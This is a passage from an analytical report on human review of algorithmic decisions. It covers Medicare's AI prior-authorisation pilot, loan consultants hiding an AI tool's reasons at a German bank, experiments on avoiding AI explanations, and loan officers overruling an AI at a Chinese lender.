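Losing the fee only returns the company to where it would have been if it had approved the request. Suppose that a wrongful refusal earns $150 if it stands, but costs the company $30 in extra handling if the doctor or patient successfully challenges it. If *p* is the probability of a successful challenge, then

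expected gain = $150 × (1 − *p*) − $30 × *p*

This is positive whenever *p* is below 83%. The dollar amounts are illustrative, but they show why audits matter more than appeals: a company can be penalised after an audit for wrongful refusals that nobody challenged. CMS's methodology document does not give the size of the deductions, so it is hard to tell whether they outweigh the fees.

### Delays and errors in 2026

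*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, June 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours to a clinic every quarter for a spinal injection. On a trip in February he learned that he now needed approval, and he had to return about a month later. The clinic then asked him to come in a third time to fill in a form about how he felt, but he has not gone.

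CMS had known about problems for months. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, describes letters that it sent to four of the six companies between January and March:

| Company | State | Problem raised by CMS |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases without a decision letter, some after 23 days; the limit for an initial decision was three |
| Zyter | Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
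| Virtix Health | Washington | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" |
| Innovaccer | Ohio | Online portal still not working after a one-month extension |

Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. The letters mostly concern administration and, as Hanson notes, do not establish that patients lost care they needed. Blank decision letters still matter for oversight, because a doctor who receives no reasons has little basis for deciding whether to challenge a refusal.

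An April survey of 16 hospitals by the Washington State Hospital Association found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that once took about two weeks to complete. Hospitals have a financial interest in the outcome, but the survey is consistent with other accounts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records and released about 1,000 pages in September. The group's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) says the records show widespread delays and denials, along with reports of harm to patients.

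WISeR seems to reduce the use of the services it targets. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises an October study by Neprash and Barnett of the first six months. Compared with other states, use of spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% and use of other targeted services by about 20%, while use of untargeted services did not change significantly. These figures do not show how many of the missing treatments patients needed, or how many did not happen because of delays or because doctors stopped requesting them.

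In July, the Senate voted 50–46 against taking up a proposal to repeal WISeR. The temporary spending law that has left the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026.

### Who pays for disagreeing

Under both systems, disagreeing with the software disadvantages the reviewer or their employer only when it favours the patient. A naviHealth case manager who sent someone home earlier than nH Predict forecast could use the saved days for other patients, and a WISeR company earns a fee if its clinician refuses a request that the software would have approved.

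The two programs differ, however, in who loses when more care is approved. naviHealth tracked case managers against the target each month, so they could see extra days of care damage their own results. WISeR's fees go to the company, and CMS's payment method does not determine how the company treats its clinicians. A clinician on a fixed salary with no target for refusals might lose nothing by approving a request. If the company set targets like naviHealth's, the clinician would face the same choice as the case managers. There seems to be no public information on how often WISeR's clinicians overrule the software when it proposes a refusal, or on what happens to those who do so most.

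Penalties can also discourage case managers from searching the notes. A case manager who expects a request for more days to fail, and to count against them if it succeeds, has little reason to look for evidence to support it. This is an inference, since STAT did not measure how much case managers read. Its interviews mainly describe people who already believed the forecast was wrong. A clearer explanation of the forecast would not have made it safer for them to say so.

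Comparing WISeR with Medicare's older approval schemes could partly test whether WISeR's fees affect decisions. Hanson reports that Medicare pays its regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, so they do not lose a fee by approving a request. These contractors already handle advance approval for some implanted spinal stimulators. If WISeR companies refused similar requests much more often, and independent doctors disagreed with the additional refusals, that would be evidence that the fees affect decisions.

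## A German bank: explanations for staff who cannot change the decision

The case managers at naviHealth could approve extra days of care, although doing so counted against them. Loan consultants at a large German bank cannot overrule the AI tool that has made the bank's loan decisions since 2017. They enter the customer's data and then have to explain the tool's decision. *‘Let Me Explain’* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) found that consultants hid the tool's reasons from customers and gave their own.

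### The page of reasons

One of the three researchers studied the bank, which has about 135,000 employees, from January 2019 to January 2025. The fieldwork included about 31 days of observation, plus interviews and informal conversations with 55 loan consultants and 15 customers.

Before 2017, consultants made the decisions themselves within general rules. In a borderline case they could approve a loan at a higher interest rate. If they refused one, they could point to something concrete, such as the customer's existing debts. Under the new system, the consultant enters the data and clicks "make a decision". The tool then either approves the loan and sets its terms or refuses it. When it refuses a loan, it also produces a page of bullet points to help the consultant understand and explain the decision.

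Consultants often found this page baffling. One described a customer who was refused despite having an above-average income and no debts. The page gave the reason as "unstable financial situation", and the consultant asked, "What is that supposed to mean?" The phrase named no payment, account or period, so neither the consultant nor the customer could check it.

In other cases the wording was clear but the consultant did not believe it, for example when the page gave low income as the reason but the consultant considered the income above average. Such a mismatch is worth following up because it could come from a typing error or a fault in the model, though it could also have an innocent cause, such as an income threshold that rises with the size of the loan. Mayer and colleagues report that consultants looked for a more believable reason to give the customer.

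The consultants kept the screen turned away and talked about inflation, new income thresholds or a bad credit history. "How should the customer know?" one of them said. In one consultation the researcher watched, the consultant blamed a problem in the customer's credit history. When the customer replied that he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted that there must be a negative entry he did not know about. The customer gave up, still puzzled. If a consultant invents a reason like this, the customer may go looking for an entry that does not exist, while a real mistake in their data goes unnoticed.

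The consultants acted mostly out of fear for their jobs. Customers had always seen them as the experts, and a consultant who read out a computer's reasons would seem unnecessary. The consultants also heard few complaints. Most customers apply for a loan once or a few times over several years, and they tended to defer to the consultant ("I guess you know best") or try another bank.

By the final visit in 2025, the bank's senior managers had begun to see a commercial problem. The bank depends on personal advice in branches, and one manager worried that customers who felt the technology did everything would move to a digital bank. Mayer and colleagues take this as a sign that hiding the page may have backfired, but the manager was talking about automation in general, so the link to the hidden page is the researchers' inference.

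### What lack of authority does

Correcting an error requires the authority to change the result, which the consultants lacked. Even a consultant who read and understood every page could have corrected only the errors that came from mistyped data. Otherwise, reading the page could help only with the conversation afterwards, which a clearer page might have improved.

The bank seems to have taken this power away because of high default rates, which it blamed on consultants' inconsistent and subjective judgements. This explanation comes from *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?* by Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), who studied what appears to be the same bank: it has the same number of staff, its tool also dates from 2017, and Mayer worked on both studies. Their example of the old system is a consultant who approves a loan for a long-standing customer she knows privately, despite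 his overdrawn account and a debt at another bank. The new tool refuses him. They report that defaults fell after the bank introduced the tool, but give no figures.

The 64 interviews, including 39 with loan consultants, also show that some staff did share the tool's reasons with customers. The bank had moved some service-desk staff into loan consulting, which they could now do without lending experience. These newcomers followed the tool's guidance and were happy to show customers a refusal. One liked that afterwards there was "no further discussion". They used the explanation more than their experienced colleagues did, but to end arguments, and it did not lead them to check the decision.

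Some experienced consultants got around the tool by changing the data. For example, the tool refused people who had not lived in Germany for long, but it did not verify the length of stay, so a consultant could turn a red result green by changing one year to two. The company that supplied the tool could see when someone altered an entry after a refusal. It usually ignored isolated cases but stepped in when it found a cluster in one branch.

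A false entry is a poor substitute for an override. An override records that a consultant disagreed with the tool, so the bank can ask why and see whether the customer repaid. When the consultant enters false details instead, the bank records an ordinary approval. If that customer repays, the bank learns nothing about lending to recent arrivals, because its records show someone who has been in the country for longer.

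Staff who cannot change a decision therefore lose the main reason to study its explanation, which is to find out whether the decision is wrong. They may still use the explanation if it helps them in other ways, such as keeping a customer's respect. A bank can avoid this situation by leaving the final decision with its loan officers, as a Chinese small-business lender discussed later does.

### Recruiters who displayed the scores

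Mayer and colleagues compare the bank with a consumer goods firm of more than 200,000 employees, where the staff did the opposite. The fieldwork there ran from October 2018 to April 2022 and included about 180 days of observation. (The paper gives the number of interviews and conversations as 46 in one place and 56 in another.)

In mid-2018 the firm introduced a tool that predicted job applicants' suitability from their personality traits. Recruiters no longer saw CVs or motivation letters. They clicked "filter out" to reject everyone below a set score, then presented the remaining candidates to senior managers in a ten-minute briefing before each interview.

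The recruiters understood the tool's output no better than the loan consultants did. It consisted of personality scores, graphs and a word cloud of dominant traits, and one recruiter said, "I have no clue why these traits were chosen." Recruiters still put it in their presentations because they expected senior managers to find a score harder to dismiss than a recruiter's opinion. The managers had always had a low opinion of recruiters' judgement and complained that weak candidates wasted their time. This mattered to recruiters because their appraisals depended partly on how many candidates passed the interview.

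At first the scores impressed the managers, but from 2019 they began to ask what the numbers meant. "So, a personality score of 59, is this good or bad?" one asked. The recruiter said it was low, and the manager wanted to know why. Late that year the recruiters began a four-month project with the tool's developers to redesign the output. The new report

- explained each score in words,
- compared the candidate with high- and low-performing employees,
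- highlighted unusually strong and weak traits, and
- suggested interview questions about them.

Managers used the new report much more. They asked candidates about their low-scoring traits and cited the scores when undecided. One manager doubted a candidate's motivation but still wanted to hire her, partly because she had the highest AI score in the group.

This made the explanation more popular, but it does not show that the firm hired better people, because Mayer and colleagues did not compare the scores with how candidates later performed. A manager who lets a score settle a doubt may be using good evidence or showing automation bias, depending on how accurate the score is. The report also looked more neutral than it was, because recruiters presented it as the tool's own output even though they had written the descriptions and chosen the comparison groups.

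Unlike the loan consultants, the managers could turn down a candidate whom the tool had recommended. But they could not consider a good applicant whom it had filtered out, because they never met that person.

### Why the two groups behaved differently

Mayer and colleagues think two conditions explain the difference. The first is whether the people receiving the decision, whom they call clients, respect the staff's expertise. Staff who have that respect hide the AI's output to protect their reputation, while staff who lack it display the output as a source of authority. The second is whether staff meet the same clients repeatedly, which lets them hear which explanations fail and improve them.

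Their third case helps separate the two conditions. At a plant-breeding company, an AI tool took over the work of seed sorters, who had judged seeds by eye and hand. Like the loan consultants, the sorters first hid the tool's output and blamed familiar defects such as colour. But the managers who shipped the seeds kept asking for specifics, so the sorters studied the tool's images, learned to relate them to how the seeds grew, and began showing the images to the managers.

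| Staff | Clients respected their expertise | Repeated contact | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan consultants | Yes | No | Hid the reasons | No change |
| Seed sorters | Yes | Yes | Hid the output | Learned to interpret it |
| Recruiters | No | Yes | Displayed the scores | Redesigned the report |

The three cases fit the pattern but cannot rule out other explanations. The bank and the seed company differ in more than how often staff meet their clients. Seed sorters worked beside the machine all day and could compare its images with real seeds. Loan consultants had only a few bullet points, and according to Strich and colleagues, the supplier did not share the decision rules with anyone at the bank. With so little to learn from, the consultants might not have improved their explanations even if customers had complained more.

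The bank's newcomers complicate the first condition too. They served the same kind of customers as their experienced colleagues, yet they showed the refusals openly. This suggests that how staff see their own expertise matters as well as how clients see it. The study also includes no case in which clients neither respected the staff nor met them regularly, so it can't show what happens then.

### What fieldwork can establish

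Watching people at work can reveal things the bank's software would miss. A usage log would probably show that the page of reasons appeared on the consultant's screen, so a researcher with only the log might count it as used. An observer in the room could see that the consultant had turned the screen away and was telling the customer something else. Researchers can also learn the consultants' motives by interviewing them, and can find out whether a practice lasts by visiting over several years.

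As is usual for fieldwork of this kind, Mayer and colleagues do not report what share of consultants hid the page, or in how many consultations. They did not test whether the bullet points matched the tool's real reasons or whether the refusals were correct, and they did not track how many dissatisfied customers left. They did not choose the three organisations in advance to test a theory. They were working on separate projects in the same group and noticed the similarity in conversation, so the three cases are more useful for suggesting an idea than for confirming it.

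The bank could test whether lack of authority is the main obstacle by letting consultants in some randomly chosen branches refer a refusal to a colleague who can reverse it, while giving other branches only a clearer page. If it is, consultants in the first group should read the reasons more carefully and find more errors. Nobody seems to have run this test at the bank.

### Sending only the unclear cases to a person

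Other German lenders let some staff depart from the system, but only in certain cases. *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), describes a traffic-light system for consumer loans of up to about €1 million. Green means approve, red means refuse, and yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, so the case goes to a risk analyst.

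The researchers interviewed 19 experts, ten of them from lenders. These experts said the systems follow rules set by the bank's management and do not use machine learning, although some staff who work with them believe they are AI. Whether the systems use machine learning makes little difference to who checks what.

Front-desk staff have almost no say over green and red cases. They can look up the credit score and other data behind a result, but the screen doesn't show these by default, and the experts said that staff rarely look. One would expect this of people who can't act on what they find, but the extra clicks may also put them off, and the interviews can't separate the two causes.

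The analysts typically decide one or two cases a day, whereas the busiest Cigna doctor signed about 3,000 denials. They see everything the bank knows about the applicant and are largely free to ignore the system's rating. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), the same team's conference paper, recommends this kind of escalation as good practice for complex decisions, which makes sense because it uses experts' time where the system is unsure. However, the team did not measure whether analysts made better decisions than the system would have, and one adviser complained of colleagues who refuse a whole industry because a single borrower in it once defaulted.

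### Errors that never turn yellow

An analyst who sees only yellow cases can correct only the errors among them. If 15 of a bank's 50 wrong decisions were yellow, even perfect analysts could not correct the other 35. The yellow share could be small, because wrong decisions aren't always borderline. The colour depends on the data in the system, so a missing fact can produce a clear red. One adviser told the HIIG team about a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment easily covered the gap, but the system's data showed no income. Widening the yellow band could catch more borderline cases, but this man would probably still be red.

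False data or a bad rule can have the same effect. A lawyer interviewed for the report described outdated and faulty entries at Schufa, Germany's main credit bureau, and a wrong entry about an unpaid debt could turn a good applicant red. The tool that Strich and colleagues studied learned to refuse everyone who had lived in Germany for less than six months, because recent arrivals had defaulted more often. Such a rule makes even a reliable borrower who arrived five months ago a clear refusal.

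Züger and colleagues report that a bank will have a person review a red case if front-desk staff flag it as an exception or the customer explicitly asks. The adviser recalled parents on parental leave who got a mortgage after a colleague agreed to process the application by hand. But someone has to hear about the customer's circumstances, and many online forms have no free-text field for explaining them. An applicant who does not know why the bank refused them also has little basis for asking for a review. EU rules that apply from 20 November 2026 give consumers a right to human intervention when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically, but they still have to request it. Most of the customers that Mayer and colleagues observed accepted the answer or went elsewhere.

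Wrong approvals are even less likely to prompt a request, since the customer has what they wanted. A debt counsellor told the HIIG team that some applicants' financial statements looked embellished and that the bank should not have granted the loans. If the figures are good enough for a green result, the application normally goes through without an analyst reviewing it.

The bank eventually finds out about some wrong approvals, because the borrower stops paying, but it gets no such signal from a wrong refusal. As Züger and colleagues point out, a bank can check for defaults only among the loans it has granted. If it refuses all recent arrivals, it will never see how many of them would have repaid, and its default rate may fall even if most of them would have. A lower default rate, which the bank in Mayer and colleagues' study wanted from its tool, is therefore no evidence that the refusals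 were right.

To find these errors, a bank could send analysts a random sample of green and red cases without showing them the colour. With 10,000 refusals a year, a 1% sample would be 100 cases, or 50 to 100 working days for one analyst at the pace the experts described. The analysts would sometimes be wrong too, so to learn whether refused applicants would have repaid, the bank would have to grant some of them a loan.

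## A lending experiment: taking the prediction and skipping the explanation

The loan consultants at the German bank had little reason to study the AI's explanation, because they could not change its decision. Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, ran an experiment in which people acting as loan officers could overrule the AI, and more than half still chose not to see its explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) found that participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager than others to see the AI's prediction but more likely to avoid the explanation.

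### The loans and the bonuses

Participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid research. They read profiles of two real, unemployed borrowers, including their race, gender and income. An AI had rated one borrower as low-risk and the other as high-risk. Participants could follow the AI and approve only the low-risk borrower, or override it and approve both. A private US lender had agreed to issue real, interest-free loans of $10,000, and would act on a participant's answers if a random draw selected them.

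Chan (2025) preregistered the design in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, planning to split 2,500 participants evenly and at random between two payment schemes. According to *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper by the sustainable-finance library Altiorem, the neutral group received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while the "lender-aligned" group received $1.00 only if the loan was repaid. The lender-aligned group could therefore lose money by approving a riskier borrower.

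A quarter of the sample first chose whether to see the AI's risk prediction. Most participants then chose whether to see an explanation, after a hint that the AI might use financial factors, a hint that it might use demographics, or no hint. For comparison, Chan showed some people the explanation automatically and never offered it to others. It came in three versions:

- a vague description of how a neural network predicts risk,
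- the same description plus SHAP values for the borrower's finances, and
- the same again, with SHAP values for race and gender as well.

In one variant, Chan removed the borrowers' race and gender and told participants whether each borrower's phone number was odd or even.

### Who looked and what they did

About 80% of participants chose to see the risk prediction and about 45% the explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Altiorem reports that lender-aligned participants were 8.8 percentage points more likely than the neutral group to avoid the explanation, a relative increase of 19.5%. Those two numbers imply how many people in the neutral group avoided it:

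8.8 ÷ 0.195 ≈ 45%

About 45% of the neutral group skipped the explanation, compared with about 54% of the lender-aligned group. These shares don't quite match the overall figure, presumably because they cover different conditions. The gap was about ten points when the wording drew attention to checking the AI for fairness. It almost vanished when phone numbers replaced race and gender, and shrank when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial.

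The explanation did affect some decisions. When it showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%, more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. That implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%, so roughly three-quarters still treated them unequally. Controlling for participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy did not change the result. Participants seem to have objected to the AI's use of race and gender without concluding that it predicted badly.

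Suppose 100 lender-aligned participants face a biased recommendation. If all of them saw the explanation, there would be about seven extra overrides. If only 46 saw it and reacted the same way, there would be about three. Avoidance would remove more than half of an already modest benefit.

### Wilful ignorance or indifference

*Wilful ignorance* means avoiding information because it would make a self-serving choice harder to justify. A lender-aligned participant who learns that the AI penalised a borrower for being non-White or female must either risk the bonus or knowingly go along with discrimination. A participant who skips the explanation can take the AI's advice without facing that choice.

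Dislike of extra reading does not explain the gap between the two groups. Chan assigned the bonuses at random, so both groups should have had about equal numbers of people who dislike reading, and those people should have disliked reading about phone numbers too. The lender-aligned group was also more likely to ask for the prediction, so its members were not avoiding information in general.

Indifference is harder to rule out because it would produce the same gap between the pay groups as wilful ignorance. A lender-aligned participant who intends to follow the AI whatever its reasons has no use for the explanation and may skip it without discomfort. A participant on a fixed bonus can act on evidence of discrimination without losing money, so has more reason to look. When the explanation concerns phone numbers, neither has much reason to look, and the gap disappears.

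Comparing explanations within the lender-aligned group would help distinguish avoidance of uncomfortable facts from indifference. Participants who were avoiding such facts should have skipped explanations about race more often than explanations about phone numbers, while indifferent participants should have skipped both about equally often. Chan claims only that the pattern is "consistent with" wilful ignorance.

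Economists have studied this problem before, using a game that Dana, Weber and Kuang devised in 2007. A player chooses between $6 and $5 for themselves. Another person receives $1 or $5 depending on the choice, but the player must click a button to see which option gives that person more. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) pooled 14 studies that used the game and found that 45% of 3,332 players did not click.

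Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested whether these players were protecting their image. In their control version, the larger payment went to a third person, so the player gained nothing by staying ignorant. Many still did not click. They concluded that image concerns explained at most 19–34% of the avoidance. Laziness, inattention and confusion were among the possible causes of the rest. The journal version (Exley and Kessler, 2023), with 6,421 participants, reached a similar conclusion.

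Chan's neutral group resembles that control because its members also had no bonus at stake. If 45% of people skip the explanation without a repayment bonus and 54% skip it with one, the bonus accounts for about 16% of the skipping in the lender-aligned group (8.8 of the 54 percentage points). So even if all the extra avoidance was wilful, most of the people in that group who skipped the explanation would probably have skipped it without the bonus.

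Some people in the neutral group may have had their own reasons to avoid the explanation. The University of Amsterdam's *Bias is not colour blind* (2025) describes research on hiring in which people often avoided learning a candidate's race or gender for fear of appearing biased, even though they knew the information would help them correct for bias. People can have that fear without being offered a bonus. But Chan's participants had already seen the borrowers' race and gender, so they would have to fear discovering how the AI had used that information.

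People who skipped the explanation still faced others' disapproval. In a later stage of Chan's experiment, participants could spend one cent to take a dollar from another person's bonus. On average, they took 13.3% of the earnings of lender-aligned people who had accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender mattered. If participants expected this reaction, skipping the explanation would have protected their self-image more than their reputation.

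### Paying less for a more useful explanation

Chan's second experiment removed the conflict between money and fairness. Participants could earn a bonus by correctly guessing whether a past loan applicant had repaid. The AI had labelled the applicant high-risk, and the file showed a two-year gap in employment. Participants could buy a one-line explanation naming the main feature behind the label.

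Chan measured how much participants valued the explanation by asking for the highest price they would pay for it. In this method, the computer then draws a price at random, and the participant buys the explanation at that price if it is no higher than their bid. Bidding low does not reduce the price and can only make participants miss a purchase they wanted, so they do best to bid what the explanation is worth to them.

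After the first bid, participants learned from a private note that the applicant had spent the two years in full-time professional training. The AI had learned from records in which such gaps usually meant the person had lost a job. The label was probably wrong if it was based mainly on the gap, but the note gave little reason to doubt a label based mainly on something else, such as debt. Participants could find out which was the case only from the explanation.

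Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the gap and the applicant's debts are equally likely to be the main reason for the label, and that before the note the chance of default is 70% in either case. Once the participant knows about the training, the chance falls to 20% if the gap was the main reason but stays at 70% if it was debt. Without the explanation, the participant has to use the average:

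(0.5 × 20%) + (0.5 × 70%) = 45%

| What the participant has | Best guess | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Default | 70% |
| Label and explanation | Default, whatever the reason | 70% |
| Label and note | Repaid | 55% |
| Label, note and explanation | Repaid if the reason was the gap, default if it was debt | 75% |

Before the participant reads the note, the explanation never changes their guess, so it doesn't improve accuracy. After the note, it raises the chance of a correct guess from 55% to 75%, which makes it worth 20 cents when a correct guess earns a $1 bonus. The note alone makes the participant less certain, because they know the label may be based on a mistake but not whether it is.

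Participants' bids fell by 25.6% after they read the note. They may have felt they now knew enough about the applicant and needed the explanation less. Bids rose by 23.7% among participants who had first worked through a short tutorial on the two possible cases.

The registered plan for *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025) was to recruit 1,000 people and give half of them the tutorial. Everyone bid first without the note and then with it, so part of the 25.6% fall could come from boredom or fading curiosity rather than the note. Boredom can't easily explain why the tutorial group's bids rose, since they bid in the same order. However, the tutorial showed people when the explanation was useful, and some may have raised their bids because they thought Chan expected it. The results are good evidence that people can follow the reasoning when someone lays it out, but weaker evidence that they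 would apply it to a new case a month later.

This mistake matters most for reviewers with soft information. The loan officer in the opening example knew that an applicant on $28,000 a year had signed a contract for a better-paid job. The importance of that fact depends on how much low income contributed to the "decline". The feature attribution gave credit score more weight than income, so the new job addressed only part of the reason for the "decline". An officer who skips the explanation because they think they already know the customer would miss this, even though, unlike the lender-aligned participants, they would have no motive to avoid it.

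### Students setting a rental price

Jenkin, Kelley and colleagues (2024) found similarly low demand for explanations in an experiment unrelated to race or lending. In *Explanation Seeking and Anomalous Recommendation Adherence*, they asked people to play hosts on a fictitious website like Airbnb. *Explaining Away AI Insights*, an article from the Smith School of Business at Queen's University in Canada, where three of the four researchers worked, describes the experiment.

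The 363 participants were university business students. They learned that similar homes had rented at prices between $110 and $170, and each chose a starting price. An adviser, either a human or an AI, then told them to raise or lower it. They could ask for an explanation before settling on a final price. Every recommendation, even one to charge less, would have increased their expected income. For example, a home with a 60% chance of renting at $160 brings in $96 on average, but the same home brings in about $110 if it has an 85% chance of renting at $130.

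Students were much less willing to follow advice to lower the price, probably because the loss of $30 is easier to feel than the better odds. An explanation should have helped most here, but only about half of the students asked for one, and they were less likely to ask the AI than the human. Many who asked kept their original price, and the researchers found that seeking an explanation had a limited effect on whether students took the advice.

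The students were somewhat more willing to accept unwelcome advice from the AI than from the human, so distrust probably doesn't explain why they asked the AI fewer questions. The researchers suggest that people think an AI is good with data but doubt they would understand its explanation. If so, some reviewers leave explanations closed because they expect to be confused. A usage log would record only that they never looked, although a clearer explanation might have changed their minds.

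### From paid participants to bank staff

Neither experiment can show what percentage of bank staff would open an explanation. In the 14 studies that Grossman and Hua pooled, the share of people who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73%. Avoidance fell sharply when the screen showed the information by default, and in one study it fell substantially when the decision to look and the decision about money were on separate screens. Chan's 45% would probably also have changed with a different layout.

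Time spent reading matters more to someone doing paid surveys than to a salaried loan officer. At $12 an hour, a minute spent on an explanation is worth 20 cents, a fifth of the lender-aligned bonus. A loan officer loses no pay by reading for a minute, unless the bank measures speed as Cigna did. But Chan excluded people who failed attention checks or did not understand that their answers could decide real loans, so the remaining participants may have been more careful than a tired employee near the end of a shift.

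Bank staff also have more at stake. Their bonuses can be far larger than a dollar, which could make them more tempted to skip the explanation. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, so an employee who sees that the AI has done so may feel obliged to report it. That could lead conscientious officers to look at explanations more often and nervous ones to look less often. Business students setting the price of an imaginary flat are even further from this situation, since their choices could not hurt a borrower or get them fired.

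Working loan officers are a better guide to behaviour in banks. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2013) tested different pay schemes on commercial loan officers and found that strong performance pay made them put more effort into screening borrowers. The trial covered 206 officers in India and about 14,370 lending decisions, according to J-PAL's *Performance Incentives for Commercial Bank Loan Officers to Improve Effort*. This fits one half of Chan's result, that people paid on repayment wanted the prediction more. But the Indian officers were looking for information that could help them earn a bonus, so the trial is weak evidence of whether they would have opened an explanation that might cost them one.

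## A Chinese small-business lender: loan officers who must interview and give reasons

Chan's participants could decide on a loan without asking for more than the borrower's profile. At a lender in China's Zhejiang province, loan officers must interview every applicant before deciding and write down their reasons afterwards. Unlike the German bank's consultants, they can also overrule the AI. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the profit on loans these officers approved with an estimate of what the company would have earned on the AI's terms. The officers did slightly better than the AI on average, but worse on about 43% of the loans.

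### From officers to AI and back

The company opened in December 2015 and lends to small-business owners. Loan officers made its lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made all of them from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then hired experienced officers from other financial institutions and gave them the final decision.

Chen and colleagues give two reasons for the change. Regulators had capped the company's interest rate at 24%, so the AI could no longer approve some risky borrowers at rates high enough to cover the expected losses. Competition had also grown, and the company wanted to reach a wider range of small businesses, for which soft information was likely to matter more. The officers therefore had to find good borrowers whom the AI would reject, as well as catch its mistakes.

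### What happens to an application

An application goes through these steps:

1. The owner applies through the app, the website or a branch. A customer officer, who handles applications but does not decide them, collects personal details and the business's accounts.
2. The AI system combines these with more than 20,000 variables from sources such as the central bank's credit registry, data vendors and records of personal spending.
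3. The system produces a report that recommends approval or refusal, along with a loan amount, interest rate and term. It suggests these terms even when it recommends refusal.
4. The company assigns the application to a loan officer at random.
5. The loan officer meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about 30 minutes and asks about anything unclear.
6. The loan officer approves or refuses the loan, sets the terms, and files a report with the reasons and any new information from the meeting.

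Officers cannot decide in seconds because they must interview the applicant. The average officer approved 792 loans in 2024, or about three per working day, and refused an unknown number. That probably leaves time to read the AI's report, but an officer can do the required interview without studying it. Chen and colleagues did not measure how much of the report officers read.

Random assignment stops applicants and customer officers from choosing a lenient loan officer. The written reasons give the company a record of why someone departed from the AI, a record that the German bank lost when its consultants entered false data. A loan officer can still decide first and look for a respectable reason afterwards, so the written reason doesn't prove that it was the real one.

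### Measuring what an officer adds

Chen and colleagues started with all 28,198 loans that the company approved in 2024. They kept 18,490 loans from 24 officers, mainly by dropping those with repayments still to come. On average, the officers were more generous than the AI in every respect:

| | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | CNY 126,947 | CNY 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
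| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that the officers approved. This is not the officers' override rate, because the data leave out every application they refused.

For each loan, Chen and colleagues calculated

officer's contribution = (profit on the officer's terms − estimated profit on the AI's terms) ÷ amount lent

In their worked example, the AI recommended a credit limit of CNY 100,000 at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved CNY 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew CNY 100,000 and repaid it within the year, which earned the company CNY 5,933 in present value. The AI's limit was half the officer's, so the researchers assumed that under the AI's terms the borrower would have drawn half as much. A loan of CNY 50,000 at the AI's higher rate would have earned CNY 3,491:

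(5,933 − 3,491) ÷ 100,000 = 2.44%

The officer seems to have added 2.44% of the amount lent. But the AI's limit would have covered everything this borrower drew. If they had drawn the full CNY 100,000 on the AI's terms, the company would have earned twice CNY 3,491, or CNY 6,982:

(5,933 − 6,982) ÷ 100,000 = −1.05%

The same decision now loses money. Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by showing that borrowers with higher limits drew more, even after accounting for differences between borrowers. But officers may set higher limits for people who say they need more money, and those people would draw more anyway.

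Across all the loans, average profit was CNY 13,153 on the officers' terms and an estimated CNY 12,109 on the AI's, a difference of about 9%. The officers' contributions averaged only 0.21% of the amount lent, and they ranged from −23.6% to +11.4% even after the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of values at each end. The worst decisions therefore lost more than the best ones gained. More than a third of the variation came from the gap between the officer's credit limit and the AI's, so officers increased their measured contribution largely by lending more.

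### What helped and what hurt

Chen and colleagues studied the written reasons to find out when officers used soft information. Research assistants sorted 2,000 of these reasons by topic, and the researchers used them to train a language model that sorted the rest. One officer, for example, attributed a borrower's rising debts to a home renovation that was now finished. The AI had data on the debts but probably not on the reason for them.

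The table shows how much higher or lower the officer's contribution was when each factor was present, in percentage points of the amount lent. On a loan of CNY 100,000, a difference of 0.46 points is CNY 460.

| Factor | Share of loans | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Comment mentions family support | 13% | +0.46 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15% | +0.44 |
| Long comment | 25% | +0.37 |
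| Client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 |
| Comment discusses business prospects | 14% | +0.22 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38% | −1.47 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5% | −1.00 |
| Officer is behind on approvals | 41% | −0.70 |
| Customer officer works in a remote area | 13% | −0.60 |
| Officer asks for documents the AI has processed | 18% | −0.48 |
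| Decision falls close to a public holiday | 5% | −0.39 |
| Decision falls in the busiest hours | 26% | −0.23 |

The company pressured loan officers to approve loans. A large screen in the meeting room showed everyone's progress in real time, and officers who had fallen behind made less profitable decisions. Remote areas were also a problem. Loan officers are supposed to visit customer officers to check that they are not misrepresenting applicants, but they probably made fewer of these trips to distant provinces.

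Chen and colleagues treat two of the factors as signs of algorithm aversion. Officers did worst on loans to borrowers who had other loans elsewhere, even though the AI should have an advantage there because the finances are more complicated. One officer told the researchers that "we have better judgement than the model". But officers might do badly on these loans because the loans are hard, not because they distrust the AI.

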